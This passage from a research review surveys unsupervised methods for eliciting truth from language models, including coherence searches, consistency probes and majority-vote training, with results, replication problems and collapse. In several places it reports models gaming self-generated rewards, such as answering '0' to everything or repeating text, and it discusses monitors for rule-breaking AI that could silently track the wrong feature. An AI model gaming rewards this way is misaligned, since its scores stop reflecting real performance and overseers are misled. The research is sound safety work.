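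This leak can raise accuracy considerably. Suppose a model judges each of five answers correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If it knows which answers share a label, it can go with the majority of its five judgments and get all five right 84% of the time. On TruthfulQA, coherent labels beat GPT-4o's by 9 points, compared with 2 to 3 points on the other tasks, and the leak may account for much of that difference. Unfortunately, TruthfulQA is the only one of the four tasks designed to separate what people often say from what is true. The leak doesn't explain all of the improvement on TruthfulQA, since repeated relabelling also improved accuracy there when Shrivastava and colleagues left the rule out.

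Unsupervised methods also compared less well with gold labels when there was more data. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly 10 points on GSM8K and Alpaca. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55%. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that larger training runs teach a model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows. They didn't test Internal Coherence Maximization at this size, partly because it takes so much computation. It predicts every existing label again at each step, and labelling 256 examples with the larger Llama model took hours on four high-end processors. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that bootstrapping's labels are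 often about as accurate as those from Internal Coherence Maximization.

Shrivastava and colleagues also failed to reproduce the original results with the published code, although Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, it reached 65% and then fell to 60%. Without gold labels, nobody could have known when to stop. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues of similar problems. The fault may lie in the code rather than the idea, but the failure makes the original accuracy figures less certain.

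These results count against the elaborate search more than against coherence. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that bootstrapping may increase mutual predictability indirectly, since the model chooses each new label based on earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues treat bootstrapping as another way of optimizing coherence. In an online discussion of Wen and colleagues' paper, the mentor of the follow-up project wrote of being "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing". Another researcher replicating the method thought that the consistency rules and words such as "truthfulness" in the task description mattered more. When this researcher asked the model to explain its TruthfulQA labels, it described one group as scientifically supported or carefully qualified and the other as myths and oversimplifications. A model could sort many of the answers that way by recognizing what a popular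 myth sounds like.

### Coherent labels and equally accurate ones

A different kind of experiment holds accuracy fixed and varies coherence. Wen and colleagues randomly changed some gold labels until the set was exactly as accurate as the labels from their search. Llama models learned much better from the search's coherent labels. The models' tolerance of a few wrong labels therefore can't explain the method's success.

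In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) ran a larger version of this test on opinions. They asked models to predict what most people in a given country or political group would say, or which reply a certain type of user would prefer. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the group's answer, whether or not the group is right. They put the labels from the search into the prompt of an instruction-tuned model, which then predicted answers to new questions. These are the results for the largest Llama model on survey questions from 13 countries.

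| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9% |
| Random labels | 61.4% |
| Labels as accurate as the coherent ones, but less coherent | 67.0% |
| Coherent labels | 71.7% |
| Gold labels | 70.9% |

Random labels didn't help here, perhaps because instruction tuning had already taught the model how to answer. That explanation would fit the idea that random labels help pretrained models mainly by showing them the format. Coherent labels were 4.7 points better than equally accurate but less coherent ones. Across six models and four data sets, they did better in 23 of 24 comparisons, and the exception was a weak model that scored close to chance.

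This is good evidence that the pattern of errors in a set of examples matters as well as their number. It is less clear that coherence is the cause. The search tends to make its mistakes where the model is wrong or unsure, while random changes also introduce errors into easy cases. A plainly wrong label on an easy question may lead the model to infer that the labels follow some other rule. Wen and colleagues similarly suspect that their labels work better because they match the model's own understanding of the task. Whatever the cause, the experiments compare labels that are equally accurate by design, so they show that coherent labels are better to learn from but do not show that making labels more coherent makes them more accurate.

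For the three countries on which their method did worst, Mahbub and colleagues obtained the true survey answer to one question in each of four splits of the data, choosing the question whose label the model was least sure of. They fixed those labels to the true answers and repeated the search. Accuracy on new questions rose in all three countries, by more than 30 points for Nigeria, but the coherence scores fell. For these countries, the labels that the model had scored as most coherent were not the most accurate, and these few true answers were enough to improve them.

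### Moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied Internal Coherence Maximization to moral questions, for which correct labels are harder to define. They used four pretrained models and three data sets, each with its own standard of correctness.

The first, Norm Bank, contains crowd workers' judgments on claims such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice." Its creators describe it as a record of what participants thought, not a guide to what is right. On a sample of 2,024 claims, the coherent labels agreed with the crowd at least 81% of the time for every model, more often than instruction-tuned versions of the models did when asked directly. The second, ETHICS, contains short scenarios labelled by English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and excludes those on which the annotators disagreed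 too much. Alizadeh and colleagues tested four of its five parts, leaving out virtue ethics. The table compares the pretrained models' direct answers with the coherent labels on two of those four.

| Model | Everyday morality | Utilitarian comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% to 86% | 52% to 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 67% to 96% | 49% to 60% |

In the utilitarian part, the model has to choose the more pleasant of two scenarios. One item compares an afternoon of hide-and-seek that made a little brother giggle with one that tired him out enough to nap without whining. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Such comparisons may also have less in common with one another than everyday judgments do, so the labels of other examples help less.

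If the search brings out opinions that are common in the pretraining text, we would expect high agreement with a consensus. That agreement makes the method useful for predicting such opinions, but its results are evidence about moral truth only to the extent that the consensus is.

The third data set combines 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 claims. One claim, for example, is that poor people have the right to own property. A model makes an error when it fails to affirm a group's right. Alizadeh and colleagues report error rates of 12.0% for the pretrained models, 9.9% for the instruction-tuned models and 4.1% for the coherent labels, and describe the difference as a reduction in social bias.

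Some of the answers counted as errors may accurately describe the world. Each claim has one version about how things are and another about how they should be. In the first version, an answer is marked wrong if it says that any group is arbitrarily arrested or held in slavery, including refugees and people from North Korea. All the models made fewer errors on the claims about how things should be. The data set also repeats each statement 213 times with only the group changed, so giving every group the same label makes the labels very easy to predict from one another. A search for mutual predictability would favour uniform answers even where the groups' real circumstances differ.

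## Experiments in which something other than truth is coherent

Burns and colleagues built Contrast-Consistent Search on the idea that truth has consistency properties that "few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method's conditions just as well. (Sebastian Farquhar also led the work on semantic entropy described earlier.)

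### Why any property can pass

Here are four questions and two probes, one that detects the right answer and one that detects whether the question begins with "Are". Each cell shows the probabilities that a probe gives to the "Yes" and "No" statements.

| Question | Right answer | Truth probe | "Are" probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are snakes mammals? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
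| Is iron a metal? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is glass a metal? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every cell the two probabilities add up to 1 and the smaller one is 0, so both probes have a loss of zero, the lowest possible. But the "Are" probe gets only two of the four questions right. The same proof works for any other property, since a probe that outputs 1 and 0 when a question has the property, and 0 and 1 when it doesn't, always has zero loss. For n questions there are 2ⁿ such probes, one for each possible set of answers.

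A second theorem covers probes that are less certain. Swapping the two probabilities in a pair reverses the probe's answer without changing its loss, so we can make the probe give any answers we like by choosing which pairs to swap. Farquhar and colleagues instead replace each probability p with 1 − p, which requires a symmetrical version of the loss.

Burns and colleagues' normalization, which subtracts average activations, doesn't prevent this. The "Are" probe detects whether the ending *matches* the first word of the question. Half of the "Yes" statements match and half don't, so subtracting their average leaves that difference in place. Truth also depends on a match, between the ending and the right answer. A commenter on *Discussion challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge*, an online post by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, replied that further normalization might therefore also remove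 the difference between true and false statements.

The theorems prove that these probes exist, not that training finds them. The probes in these experiments are linear, so they can detect only properties that the model's activations encode along a single direction. That excludes most of the 2ⁿ possibilities. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain which of the remaining ones training is likely to find. Let X and Y be the strength of a feature in the two statements of a pair, each with an average of zero after normalization. Then

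average of (X − Y)² = average of X² + average of Y² − 2 × average of XY

The first two terms on the right are large when the feature is strong, which lets a probe give confident answers. The last term increases the total when X and Y tend to have opposite signs, as consistency requires. A search for confident and consistent answers therefore favours whichever feature differs most between paired statements.

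Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, finds the direction of greatest variation without any consistency condition. Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA's answers matched those of Contrast-Consistent Search more often than the two methods' accuracy alone would explain, so the consistency condition may contribute little to the success of Contrast-Consistent Search.

### Irrelevant words and a character's opinion

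Farquhar and colleagues tested this with film reviews, which a model had to classify as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, probes on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla identified the sentiment well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%, and PCA mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. They also trained 50 probes with Contrast-Consistent Search, varying only the random starting values, and a substantial number identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Probes trained on the correct sentiment labels still identified the sentiment, so the activations contained that information.

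In the next experiment, each prompt described Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. Most probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may only detect whether the word she used matches the word at the end of the prompt, and may not represent her belief.

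Laurito and colleagues repeated both experiments with Mistral-7B and tried to fix the problem by grouping prompts with similar activations and normalizing each group separately. Every prompt in the "Banana" group has the same added word, so whether that word matches the ending depends only on the ending, and normalization removes that information. The table gives average percentage accuracy on sentiment.

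| Method | Random word added | Alice's opinion added |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 53 | 56 |
| The same, with separate normalization | 77 | 77 |
| PCA | 51 | 68 |
| The same, with separate normalization | 81 | 69 |
| Probe trained on gold labels | 94 | 85 |

The distractions lowered accuracy here too, but the probes didn't always learn the rival feature instead. Only a few of the Mistral probes tracked Alice's opinion, even though most were close to chance on sentiment. Other models' probes tracked it more often, but still less often than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the failure with any of three models on another of the earlier data sets, which concerned the topics of short texts.

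### Features more salient than truth

The theorems apply to consistency between a statement and its negation. Mutual predictability, the score behind Internal Coherence Maximization, is more demanding, because most of the 2ⁿ ways to label a data set follow no pattern that a model could recognize and so score badly. The poems about the sun, described earlier, showed that a search can miss a concept that isn't salient to the model. A wrong pattern that is more salient than truth could still lead the search to a different set of labels.

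Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested this with pretrained Llama 3.1 models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for the experiments on salient features. They compared direct questions, prompts containing randomly labelled examples, Contrast-Consistent Search, PCA and bootstrapping, which they used in place of the much slower Internal Coherence Maximization. They also trained probes on an easy task with known answers, judging which of two numbers is larger, and used methods with gold labels as an upper limit. They tested no fine-tuning methods, so the results are only indirect evidence about the experiments that came closest to gold-label accuracy.

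The model saw one correct and one incorrect solution to each of a set of school mathematics problems and had to judge which was better. Canavan and colleagues then made one of three changes that favoured or marked a randomly chosen solution.

| Change | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says that a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
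| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. They had no separate measure of salience, so this explanation partly restates the result. Unlike the other two features, a professor's answer to a school problem is usually right in ordinary text, so relying on it would usually help a model predict text. In the experiment, they chose the professor's answer at random, which made it unrelated to the right answer.

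Two other data sets already contained rival features. One consists of political statements labeled for factual correctness and for political stance, which are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's labels matched stance better than correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched stance better for every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many probes' scores. Part of the reason may be that a small model answering without step-by-step reasoning may be unable to tell whether many political claims are true. Even so, those labels described something other than the property specified in the prompt.

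The other data set contains comments from news sites, some of them toxic and some sexually explicit. When the prompt asked about explicitness, the labels from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Only the wording of the prompt indicated which feature the researchers wanted, and it was often not enough to make the labels track that feature rather than the other.

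The witness model helps explain these failures. Suppose a hundred witnesses each attend a different police line-up, and all of them pick out the man in the red coat. Anyone who has seen the first ninety choices can predict the last ten. But if coats have nothing to do with guilt, the choices are no more accurate than random guesses. The witnesses can agree in this way without conferring or copying one another, because each relies on the same irrelevant clue.

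Like these accusations, labels that follow a professor's random opinion have a likelihood ratio of 1, because a false claim is as likely to be labelled "true" as a true one. We also can't tell from the labels' coherence which feature they follow. Suppose we think there is a 70% chance that truth is the most salient feature of a data set and a 30% chance that it is something unrelated. If a search would find equally coherent labels in both cases, finding them leaves the chance at 70%. Lewis's argument relied on false stories being unlikely to agree, but errors that follow a salient feature share a pattern.

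### Unbalanced data and questions without answers

Many uses of these methods involve looking for rare events, such as an AI system breaking a rule, so nearly all the training examples may belong to one class. This could be a serious problem for Contrast-Consistent Search. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "Yes" statement is false and every "No" statement is true. Subtracting the average for each ending should then remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". The same applies if every claim is right.

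Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct mathematics solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%. Contrast-Consistent Search and PCA did much worse with only correct solutions than with balanced data, as expected. But they did at least as well with only incorrect solutions as with balanced data, which the argument doesn't explain.

The methods did worse on a more realistic data set of shell commands, some of them malicious. Canavan and colleagues scored each method by the probability that it ranked a random safe example above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except the probe trained on number comparisons, which never uses the unbalanced data. That probe reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 0.67 with the smaller model, although Contrast-Consistent Search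 could reach 0.75 with the smaller model when the data were balanced. Canavan and colleagues add in their online summary that scores were already low with balanced data, partly because of salient features such as answer length.

A third test mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct label. A good method should give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and opinions scores in between. To check this, Canavan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics:

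relative confidence = ½ Var(M) / (½ Var(M) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (mean of M − mean of P)²)

where M stands for the mathematics scores and P for the political ones. The result is 100% if all the political scores equal the average mathematics score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the averages are equal and the political scores spread half as widely as the mathematics scores, it is 80%.

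With the larger Llama model, some methods ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time, but no method without gold labels reached a relative confidence of 60%. Some methods had learned to separate mathematics from politics, which lowers relative confidence through the last term of the formula. Bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers correct. These labels are very coherent, because a model that recognizes the pattern can predict each one from the others, but the political questions had no true answers for the labels to match.

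### Combining predictors and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combines many predictors, in the hope that at least one tracks truth. They took 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or directions found by PCA, and used each one to label the training set. If a probe's labels matched those of the current combination on more than half of the examples, they added its scores to the combination. Otherwise, they subtracted them.

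Like a majority vote, this procedure strengthens the wrong answer if most of the probes respond to political leaning. Ensembles of PCA probes did not follow political leaning in the data set of political statements, but they did follow the rival feature in the news comments. Rescaling the probes so that none could dominate lowered accuracy when the prompt included the professor's opinion.

The second remedy adds gold labels from the easy number comparisons. One version trains a single probe jointly on the easy labels and on the consistency of its answers to the hard questions. Another combines the two remedies by giving probes in an ensemble more weight if they do well on the easy task.

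Labels can rule out rival features that coherence cannot. In the example at the start of this section, anyone who knows that snakes aren't mammals can reject the "Are" probe. Knowing that cats are mammals doesn't help, because both probes give that answer. Labels for easy questions are therefore useful only if the rival feature and truth give different answers to some of those questions. A probe that detected what most educated people believe would pass nearly any test made of easy questions, but fail on the hard questions where those people are wrong.

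Neither remedy worked reliably across the three challenges, though each sometimes outperformed the existing methods. Canavan and colleagues also tried Laurito and colleagues' separate normalization on the problems that included the professor's opinion, but it did not noticeably improve either Contrast-Consistent Search or PCA.

### Whether the tests are contrived

Nobody who wanted accurate labels would add "Banana" to half of their prompts, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that this change was heavy-handed. But they argue that real data can contain distractions no one has noticed, such as whether a question begins with "What" or "Why". People who misunderstand the subject may also introduce a misleading feature through the way they word the prompts.

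They also expect a more serious kind of rival to truth. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes data sets for studying such rivals. In one, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but is not instructed to express it. Other data sets separate truth from how likely a statement is and from whether the model is following instructions.

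The evidence that unsupervised methods find such beliefs is weaker than the evidence about inserted words. Farquhar and colleagues looked for cases in which Contrast-Consistent Search picked up the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, but found mostly inconsistent and inaccurate predictors. Most of the researchers still thought their original hypothesis was 90–95% likely to be right, and one thought it was 75% likely.

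The objection that these experiments are artificial applies less to Canavan and colleagues' political statements and news comments, because the rival features were already in the data. The tests that produced the good results may also have been unusually favourable. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues note in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that their training sets were roughly balanced, contained no common feature more salient than truth, and had an objective answer for every example. But Canavan and colleagues chose their data sets to be difficult, so we can't infer from their experiments how often a rival feature would make these methods fail in ordinary use.

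Researchers can run some checks without gold labels, such as rewording a prompt in ways that shouldn't matter and seeing whether the method's labels change. When Laurito and colleagues told Mistral-7B to interpret claims literally and avoid common myths, the average accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search on a set of factual claims rose from 66% to 73%. Attributing the answers to a careful professor raised it to 76%. This check has the same limits as the comparisons of reworded questions described earlier, and it would miss a rival feature present under every wording.

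Canavan and colleagues' main reply is that people most need unsupervised methods where they have no correct answers to check against. Their example is a system that looks for AI models breaking the law in ways humans wouldn't notice. If it sorted records by length instead of legality, its labels could still be coherent, and its developers might not discover the fault until it had missed something catastrophic.

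## Training runs that reward agreement among a model's own answers

The searches described so far look for labels that fit together across many questions. A simpler kind of coherence is agreement among repeated answers to one question. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues used it without any training, by sampling several chains of reasoning for each question and keeping the most common final answer. Other researchers later used agreement with the most common answer as a training reward.

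### What more samples can and cannot do

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 60 of them it gives the right answer in 70% of samples, and on the other 40 it gives the wrong answer in 70% of samples. A majority vote over many samples will be right on about 60 of the 100 questions.

| Samples per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 56% |
| 11 | 58% |
| 101 | 60% |

Condorcet's theorem applies to each question separately. More samples make the majority almost certain to be right on the 60 questions and almost certain to be wrong on the 40 misleading ones, so accuracy can't exceed 60% however many samples are taken. Eleven samples for a misleading question include at least one right answer 98% of the time, but a majority vote can't identify it.

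### The vote as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning, a method from Zuo and colleagues, trains a model on the questions it has to answer, without showing it the correct answers. For each question, the method samples 64 answers from the model and uses the most frequent one as the label. It then trains the model on 32 of those samples, with a reward of 1 if a sample matches the label and 0 otherwise.

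The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 answers match, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each matching answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. The update makes answers with positive weights more probable and those with negative weights less probable. The next vote uses the updated model's answers, so the labels can change during training. When all the answers to a question agree, every weight is 0 and the question doesn't contribute to the update.

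The table shows the percentage of single samples that were correct before and after training. AIME and GPQA are the mathematics and science tests introduced earlier, and MATH-500 is another set of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 to 40.2 | 46.7 to 83.4 | 29.1 to 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 to 15.8 | 32.7 to 73.0 | 24.9 to 26.1 |
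| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 to 10.0 | 48.6 to 63.7 | 30.8 to 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 to 46.7 | 82.3 to 89.3 | 48.1 to 53.0 |

Training improves accuracy in mathematics by a large margin, sometimes beyond what voting with the original model could have achieved. On a third set of competition problems, the smaller Qwen model's single samples after training were more than 20 points more accurate than its initial 16-sample vote. The 60% ceiling in the example above depends on the most common answer to each question staying the same. The model uses the same weights for every question, so a training update for one question can change its most common answer to another.

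Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematical ability, since many of the early failures may have been answers that rambled or never finished. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right, compared with 36% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71% were right.

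Models that could already present an answer gained much less. In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained three instruction-tuned models on a separate set of problems and tested them on MATH-500.

| Model | One answer | Vote of four answers | One answer after majority-vote training | One answer after gold-label training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0% | 49.6% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
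| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.6% | 66.2% | 67.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 78.2% |

Majority-vote training added only 2 to 4 points here, but training on gold labels added hardly any more. The two kinds of label differ most on hard questions. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the AIME 2024 problems themselves. The model reached 22% with majority votes and 63% with gold labels. The 63% overstates the benefit of gold labels, because a model trained on the answers to its test can memorize them.

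### Gains from wrong labels

When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on the AIME problems, only 37% of its majority answers were right, but Zuo and colleagues calculate that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit" and think it explains why the method works on hard problems.

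Even if 92% of the rewards are correct, training can still reinforce wrong answers. Suppose two of ten samples give the same wrong answer and the other eight give eight different wrong answers. The two matching samples get a reward of 1, which is incorrect, and the other eight get 0, which is correct, so 80% of the rewards are correct. But each matching sample gets a weight of +2 and each of the others −0.5, so the update reinforces only a wrong answer. Giving all ten samples a reward of 0 would be 100% accurate but teach the model nothing. Reward accuracy also falls as training makes the samples agree on a wrong answer, and if all ten give that answer, all ten rewards are wrong.

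Yang and colleagues say the same mechanism makes models converge too quickly. In their AIME run, the share of samples that matched the vote rose much faster than it did in training with gold labels. It peaked at around step 125, and accuracy then levelled off.

Even so, models can improve when nearly all the labels are wrong. He et al. picked 32 problems on which the majority answer of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, was usually wrong, and trained the model using its majority answers as labels. After 100 steps, none of the labels was right, and the model's sampled answers were nearly unanimous. The model still got better at two sets of competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

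In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels replaced, while Llama models did worse once half were replaced.

Better scores after majority-vote training are weak evidence that the votes were right, because training on wrong labels can also raise scores. It can teach a model to finish its answers or to commit to the answer it already favours on other questions. He et al. trained a model separately on six problems for which its most highly rewarded sample was mostly wrong, and its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. Scores may also rise because errors in the labels partly cancel across questions.

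### Why accuracy stops rising, and why it falls

He and colleagues also analysed what the reward does to a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives its majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best the model can do in one round is to move to

p_new = p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each full round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and p starts at 0.40, three full rounds raise it to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93. Real training moves only part of the way in each round. The probabilities of all the other answers shrink in proportion, including that of the right answer if the majority is wrong.

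He et al. conclude that p approaches 1 if the majority answer never changes and p rises at every step. These two assumptions aren't quite enough, because p could rise at every step and still level off at 0.8. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* states a similar result, in which the model's most probable answer ends up with all the probability, whether or not it is right. A permanent penalty for moving away from the original model would keep p below 1, but only slightly if the penalty is weak. With a penalty weight β of 0.1 and p starting at 0.40, the limit is 0.9999.

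On the 100 questions above, this process would make every sample match the original majority answer, so accuracy would be 60%. This explains why accuracy stops rising, but not why it would fall below that of the original vote.

In longer runs, accuracy does fall. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training on majority votes worked at least as well as training on gold labels. Then the majority-vote reward kept climbing while accuracy on test problems dropped. They tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of samples, but even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

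Rahman and colleagues saw a similar collapse on science questions. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while under a majority-vote reward, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards a single output. Only the models with extra training in mathematics improved under this reward. Rahman and colleagues also cite a 2025 report by Shafayat and colleagues that describes similar collapses.

Zhang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model answers "0" to every mathematics problem and earns the full reward because its answers always agree. The model's answers no longer depend on the question, which an analysis of a single question can't show. This kind of collapse depends on the model using the same weights for every question, because an update that makes an answer more probable on one question can make it more probable on others.

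Whether training collapses depends heavily on the size of the training set. In experiments by He and colleagues, 600-step runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while runs on 512 to 16,384 problems collapsed. They argue that a model can memorize answers to a few problems with small, local changes to its weights, while thousands of problems force a change in its general behaviour. Test-time training usually involves small sets, such as the 30 problems in AIME 2024, which may be why Zuo and colleagues reported steady gains.

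The outcome also depends on the model. Under the same reward, Llama 3.1 8B without instruction tuning failed by step 40, while a small Qwen model trained on another model's reasoning still had more than 80% of its rewards correct at the end. Among seven models, those that took longer to collapse generally also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. He and colleagues therefore propose the time to collapse as a low-compute test of which models are worth training. They say the test needs no gold labels, but they define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of rewards are correct, which can't be measured without gold labels. Stopping a run before accuracy falls is difficult for the same reason.

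### An early race between two answers

The proof that the majority answer wins assumes that the majority never changes. But a vote with few samples can easily pick the second most common answer. If a model gives answer A in 55% of samples and B in 45%, B gets more votes than A in 26% of groups of eight, and another 26% of groups are tied. If B wins early, the model becomes more likely to answer B, which makes further wins for B more likely.

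In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) count a question as locked into an answer once that answer reaches a probability of 95%. In the sets of questions that they kept training on for 300 steps, 1,792 questions locked in, and no other answer overtook the winner afterwards. The outcome is usually settled long before a question locks in, while the two leading answers are still close.

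In the simplest version of their law, the updates to one answer have no side effects on the others. For two close leaders and small training steps,

P(runner-up wins) ≈ P(Z > gap / noise)

where Z is a random number from the standard normal distribution. The gap is the logarithm of the ratio between the two starting probabilities. The noise measures how far chance in the votes can push the gap, and it grows with the square root of the step size. If the leaders start at 0.40 and 0.36, the gap is 0.105. With a noise of 0.2, the runner-up wins 30% of the time. Steps a quarter of the size halve the noise, and the runner-up then wins 15% of the time.

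At 30%, two training runs from the same starting model would lock into different answers 42% of the time. In those cases, each run would end up unanimous, and at least one would be wrong. Smaller steps or more samples per vote make the outcome less random, but they help only where the initial leading answer is right. Hwang and colleagues trained on 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of them.

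In a real network, the updates have side effects. Suppose B and D lead, and D's score depends on many of the same weights as a trailing answer, F. Votes for B or D push F's score down, which also lowers D's score, so B can win even if D started slightly ahead. The simple law ignores this effect and predicted the outcomes badly. Hwang and colleagues therefore measured the side effects in each model before training and included them in a simulation of the competition between answers. Their predictions of whether the initial leader would win had Brier scores 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes themselves.

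Training many questions together made the result less predictable from the starting probabilities. In sets of 64 questions, the answer that started out most probable won 68% of the time, compared with 83% in the simulation of training the same questions separately. The assumption that the majority never changes failed for about a third of these questions. Hwang and colleagues selected questions on which no answer started above 95%, and they studied only single-letter answers. They leave open whether the law holds for long chains of reasoning.

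### Losing agreement as evidence

Suppose that, before training, a model samples several answers to each of 100 questions, and its majority answer is right on 60 of them. The samples are unanimous on 60% of the questions where the majority answer is right and on 20% of those where it is wrong, so unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of the majority answer being right.

| | Majority right | Majority wrong | Accuracy of unanimous answers |
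|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous before training | 36 | 8 | 82% |
| Unanimous after training | 60 | 40 | 60% |

After training, the samples are unanimous on every question, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Before, a person could rely on the 44 unanimous answers and send the other 56 questions to an expert. Now they have no way to choose which questions to send. This can be a loss even if training improves the model. If accuracy rose to 70%, a unanimous answer would still be less trustworthy than before.

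How much evidence developers could lose depends on the model and the questions. On the four-option science questions described earlier, high agreement among GPT-4.1's answers had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Developers can preserve the evidence by recording the votes before training, but those votes provide little evidence about any answer that training has since changed.

The reward also discards most of the information in a vote, since results of 33 to 31 and 64 to 0 produce the same label. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a majority-vote reward carries no more information about correctness than the sampled answer does. The two amounts could be equal, so the proof doesn't establish that information is lost, but the two votes above illustrate how it can be.

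### Rewards for confidence

Some training runs skip the vote and reward the model's confidence instead. They can reward a high probability for the whole answer, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, or low entropy in the model's choice of each token. They can also reward self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from being equal.

A model can exploit each reward in a different way. The probability reward favors short answers, and in He and colleagues' experiments it produced answers that were too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12, while a 200-token answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. The entropy rewards are averages over tokens, and a model can lower the average by repeating itself, since repeated text is easy to predict. The runs with these rewards ended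 in repetition. Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, but Rahman and colleagues found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried.

He et al. also trained a model on 25 mathematics problems one at a time, with an entropy reward. The model's preferred answer went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became surer of its initial answer.

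### Safeguards

One precaution is to reward an answer only when it clearly wins the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes strict criteria for rewarding an answer, because weak majorities add noise. This helps when the vote is close, but not when most of the model's answers share the same mistake. In the example of 100 questions, the wrong answer to a misleading question has the same 70% support as the right answer to an easy one, so no threshold can exclude the wrong answer and keep the right one.

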